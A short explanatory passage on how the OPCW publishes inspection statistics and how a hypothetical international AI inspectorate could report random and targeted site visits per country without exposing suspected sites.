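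The OPCW's annual reports show how much an inspectorate can publish without naming sites. They also describe faults, such as the relevance score's weak effect within each pool. After some governments complained that inspectors returned too soon to the same plants, the Secretariat changed the selection method in 2019. The OPCW then reported that its plan for 2020 had a much longer average interval between repeat inspections. The number of countries due for an OCPF inspection also rose to 46.

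An AI inspectorate could publish similar figures each year, listing random and targeted visits separately for each country. In a country with only three sites, this might reveal which one had attracted suspicion, so the inspectorate could combine the figures for small countries or delay publishing them by several years.

The inspectorate should also publish the number of visits each country could have expected under the selection rule, because chance alone can make a fair selection look biased. A country with an expected number of five will get seven or more in about one year in four. In the OPCW's plan for 2020, countries with 100 to 160 plants were due to receive between three and seven inspections, and a government with seven might easily have suspected bias.
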